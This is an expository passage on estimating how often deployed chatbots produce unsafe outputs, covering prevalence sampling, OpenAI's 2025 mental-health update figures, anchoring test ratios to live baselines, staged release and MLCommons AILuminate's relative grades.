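The estimated rate is 24.4 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 31. People reviewing 10,750 random responses from the whole sample would have found only two or three unsafe ones. The method also handles the false positives that make up most of a scorer's raw count when unsafe responses are rare, because people check the high-scoring responses.

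The interval assumes that the low-scoring group contains no unsafe outputs, and 5,000 reviews aren't enough to establish that. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of that group could be unsafe, which would add 57 per 100,000 to the rate, more than twice the estimate. Reducing this possible addition to 2 per 100,000 would take about 142,500 reviews with no unsafe outputs. It would take less work to collect unsafe responses found in other ways, such as through user complaints, and check whether the scorer gives any of them a low score.

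A live rate also covers only the traffic the operator samples. OpenAI's live rates leave out temporary chats, business accounts and requests from other companies' software. If the excluded traffic were a tenth of the total and had an unsafe rate of 200 per 100,000, the rate for all traffic would be 42 per 100,000 instead of 24.4.

Some harms don't show in the text. A reviewer can't see whether a user acted on a response, or whether someone split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts and sent them from several accounts. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that halving a toxicity score on a test doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

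### Prevalence on social media

Social media companies have published live rates of this kind for years under the name "prevalence". Facebook (2019) compared the method to air-quality stations, which estimate the concentration of pollutants from samples of air. The unit is usually a view, so a post counts for more when more people see it. Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) reports that bullying and harassment made up about 8 per 10,000 views on Facebook and 4 to 5 per 10,000 on Instagram.

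Facebook considers prevalence more important than a more flattering figure it also publishes, the share of removed hate speech that its software found before users did. Facebook (2021) reported that this share had risen to more than 97%, from 23.6% when it began reporting. But the share leaves out hate speech that neither the software nor users found. A chatbot operator who reports only how many unsafe outputs her filters blocked has the same problem, since that count doesn't show how many got through.

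Platforms also leave some traffic out of their measurements. Meta's *Prevalence metric* covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct. Nearly all chatbot traffic resembles those private conversations, so chatbot operators face the privacy problem across most of their service.

Meta's experience also shows that a measured rate can change because the labels change. In a report quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta said the prevalence of nudity and of violent content had risen on both platforms, largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organized their work. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence, which could cause another break in the series. An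 operator can estimate the size of such a break by labelling the same batch of responses under both the old and new procedures.

Outsiders can't easily measure prevalence, but they can examine how a company measures it. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) contains an outside assessment of the company's enforcement metrics, including prevalence, for the last quarter of 2021. The assessors concluded that the metrics were fairly stated in all material respects.

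### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published both test results and live estimates for an update to ChatGPT's default model, so readers can check whether a ratio from a test held in live traffic. The update, released on October 3, was meant to improve replies to people in distress. OpenAI compared the new version with the one from August 15 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, more than 1,000 about suicide, and a similar set about emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also estimated how much less often the model's replies in production fell short of the desired behaviour.

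| Area | Test failures, August | Test failures, October | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

The test and the live estimates both show that the update helped in all three areas, but they show similar-sized improvements only for suicide. On the mental health test, the failure rate fell to 11% of its earlier value, while OpenAI estimates that the production rate fell only to 35%. Multiplying the old live rate by the test ratio would therefore have given a new rate about a third of OpenAI's estimate. The error for emotional reliance would have been about as large. For suicide, the prediction would have been about 12% too high.

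OpenAI's choice of conversations probably explains part of this. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases where its existing models fell short. Choosing prompts on which the old model fails exaggerates the new model's improvement.

The live estimates also have weaknesses. OpenAI gives no sample sizes or intervals for them, and it warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can greatly affect the numbers. The estimates also compare different periods, not randomly chosen groups of users. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for suicide to additional safeguards as well as the new model. Around the same time, it began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the agreement between the test and the live estimate for suicide could be partly luck.

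OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model. They found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, depending on the area. We can't use these percentages to check the ones in the table, because the table compares the new model with a different older model. When several clinicians rated the same reply, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

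None of these figures is an absolute rate of bad replies. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it doesn't give the share of replies to those messages that fell short. Everything it published is consistent with a share of either 20% or 2% before the update. After a 65% fall, the first would leave 7%, or 0.7 bad replies per 100,000 messages overall, and the second would leave 0.07 per 100,000.

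### Anchoring a ratio to a live baseline

Multiplying a live baseline by a ratio from a test is called anchoring here. With a live rate of 24.4 per 100,000 under A and a test ratio of 1.2, the estimate for B is 29.3 per 100,000. Both numbers have sampling errors, and if they come from separate data, the errors combine as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln \hat r_B) \approx \operatorname{Var}(\ln \hat r_A) + \operatorname{Var}(\ln \hat\rho) .$$

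In the live sample above, the standard error of the baseline is about 13.4% of its value. The ratio of 1.2 comes from the earlier paired test, where 100 of 1,000 outputs were unsafe under A, 120 were unsafe under B, and 50 labels flipped. The standard error of its logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50}{100 \times 120}} \approx 0.065 ,$$

or about 6.5%. Together they give $\sqrt{13.4^2 + 6.5^2}$, or about 15%, so the 95% interval for B's live rate runs from about 22 to 39 per 100,000.

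The baseline contributes about four-fifths of that variance, so running more test prompts would hardly narrow the interval. But the ratio matters more for the number of *extra* unsafe outputs that B causes. The ratio's 95% interval is 1.06 to 1.36, so even if the baseline were exactly 24.4, B could be adding 1.4 to 8.8 unsafe outputs per 100,000.

The interval covers only sampling error and assumes that the live ratio equals the test ratio. In one of the earlier examples where B affected only some kinds of request, B's live rate was 26.4. In the other, it was 21.5, which is lower than A's.

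A live measurement can help with this problem too. The live ratio depends on what share of A's unsafe outputs comes from each kind of request, and people who review live responses can estimate those shares by recording which kind of request led to each unsafe response. If harmful requests cause 41% of A's unsafe outputs, a test of harmful requests covers less than half of them, and she can test the other kinds of request before relying on the ratio.

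Anchoring can give a badly wrong rate when the two models were trained separately. For violent wrongdoing, multiplying GPT-5's live rate by the ratio of GPT-5.1's score to GPT-5's on Challenging Prompts gives an estimate of about 80 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1, but Williams and colleagues measured a live rate of 19.7. The ratio should usually be more reliable between two serving conditions of one model, though none of the batching or quantization studies described earlier checked its ratio against live traffic.

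The baseline also goes out of date as live rates drift from week to week, so the operator should measure A's rate shortly before she makes the change.

### Live experiments and staged release

An operator can avoid the assumption about ratios by testing B on live traffic in a randomized experiment. She assigns users to A or B at random and measures the rate in each group. Both groups send the same mix of requests at the start, and any later difference in what they ask is caused by the serving condition. The experiment therefore gives both a comparison and two absolute rates.

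The drawback is that real users receive the unsafe outputs. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise from 24.4 to 29.3 per 100,000 takes about 1.8 million responses per condition, even with a perfect scorer. Users assigned to B would receive about 530 unsafe outputs during the experiment, nearly 90 more than if they had stayed with A. The operator would need a larger sample if some users cause many of the failures. With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.05 between those responses, the design effect nearly doubles the required sample.

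Rare failures would probably not appear. If an unsafe output occurs once in 10 million responses, a set of 1.8 million has about an 84% chance of containing none.

She can reduce the exposure by generating B's reply to a sample of live requests without showing it to anyone. This is replay with very recent conversations, and it allows a paired comparison on the real traffic mix. It can't show how users would have responded to B, or whether a tool call she blocked would have done damage.

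Staged release also limits the exposure. The operator gives B to 1% of users, then to 10%, then to everyone, and stops if the unsafe rate is too high. Suppose the service sends 100 million responses a day and B multiplies the unsafe rate by ten. The first 10,000 responses under B will then contain about 24 unsafe ones instead of two or three, and the operator can stop the release within minutes if she scores and reviews them that quickly.

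A rise of 20% is much harder to detect. With B on 1% of traffic, a perfect scorer would need about a day's responses to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a realistic scorer would need many more. In that day B would produce about 290 unsafe outputs, compared with 29,300 if everyone had received it. This calculation assumes the operator chooses the 1% at random. If the first users are employees or volunteers, a difference in the rate could come from the users rather than from B.

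### What a comparison can decide

A comparison is enough to block a regression. If condition B clearly produces more unsafe outputs than condition A on every kind of request and has no benefit that could justify the increase, the operator can reject B without knowing either live rate. She can also use a comparison to choose the safer of two conditions when they cost the same and she has to use one of them.

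B can be no worse than A and still be unacceptable, because A's unsafe-output rate may be too high. An operator who approves B because it is no worse than A is relying on an earlier judgment that A was safe enough, and that judgment must have depended on an absolute rate or an assumption about one.

Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive releases has an unsafe rate 10% higher than the last, and the operator passes each one as "about the same". The rate after the tenth release is

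$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times the original, so 24.4 per 100,000 has become 63. Each individual decision looks reasonable. A single percentage-point margin wouldn't necessarily stop the increase, since a rise from 10% to 11% on a test of harmful requests passes any margin of two points.

Changes of this size occur in published results. In OpenAI's October 2025 update, the model improved on 12 of 13 tests of disallowed content, but its unsafe rate on the extremism test rose from 6.7% to 7.5%, a relative increase of 12%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so the increase could be due to chance. Ten successive real increases of 12% would roughly triple the rate.

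Comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier release, as well as with the latest one, would catch this kind of drift sooner. If the operator allows a rate at most 20% above the fixed release's, a second 10% increase breaks the limit, because $1.1^2$ is 1.21. She has to keep the old model available and run it on the same prompts with the same scorer. Even then, only a live measurement would reveal a rise in the live rate caused by a change in what users ask.

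Safety thresholds usually require absolute rates. Yu and colleagues point out that engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. Evidence that one braking system fails 20% less often than another doesn't show that either meets such a target.

An operator also needs absolute rates to judge whether the benefits of a change justify the extra unsafe outputs. Suppose B saves 10,000 dollars a day on a service that sends 100 million responses a day, and raises the unsafe rate by 20%. If the baseline is 24.4 per 100,000, B causes 4,880 extra unsafe outputs a day and saves about two dollars for each. If the baseline is one in 10 million, B causes two extra unsafe outputs a day and saves 5,000 dollars for each. An operator could reasonably reject B in the first case and accept it in the second, even though the ratio is 1.2 in both. The decision would also depend on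 how serious the outputs are.

### Relative grades in AILuminate

MLCommons' AILuminate, a widely used safety benchmark, uses both absolute rates and comparisons. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. Of its five grades, only the highest depends on the unsafe rate alone.

| Grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses |
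| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons takes the two models that do best on the test among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the higher of their unsafe rates as the reference. As small open models improve, the reference rate should fall and the grades should become harder to earn. If the reference rate fell from 2% to 1%, a system with an unsafe rate of 2% would drop from Good to Fair without having changed. A system could also get worse and keep its grade if the reference got worse at the same pace.

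MLCommons designed its scorer to miss few unsafe responses, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. According to the paper, the reference rate contains the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on the relative grades. Some of the effect remains, because adding equal numbers of false positives to both rates pulls their ratio towards 1. Suppose the true rates are 3% for a system and 1% for the reference, and the scorer catches every unsafe response but also flags 2% of safe ones. The measured rates are then 4.9% and 3.0%, so a system that should be graded Poor is graded Fair.

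The fixed threshold for Excellent, 0.1%, has no such protection. With the same scorer, a system that never produced an unsafe response would have a measured rate of 2%, 20 times the limit. Of the 15 systems in the English results on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, none is rated Excellent, four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Even an Excellent rating wouldn't establish a live rate below 0.1%, because MLCommons' contractors wrote the prompts to provoke unsafe responses.

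In the same results, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B are each graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their outputs. MLCommons says in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that any change affecting how a system turns prompts into responses makes it a different system for the benchmark. A company that compresses a graded model or changes its system prompt therefore can't assume that the old grade still applies.

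In June 2026, MLCommons listed the current safety test as version 1.0, alongside a draft jailbreak test numbered 0.5. Its list of common questions refers to version 1.1, which added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). The English results come with a warning that a good grade indicates a model's risk is no higher than that of the reference models, "not that it is risk free". The French results carry a stronger warning that the tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal weaknesses but can't show that a model is safe.

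MLCommons isn't fully consistent about what a Good grade means. Its list of common questions calls it "a competitive level of safety" in one answer and "the minimum acceptable level of safety" in another. The first fits a grade based on a comparison with two reference models. The second would require judging that the reference models' unsafe rate is acceptable for a given use, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often those models produce unsafe outputs in live traffic.
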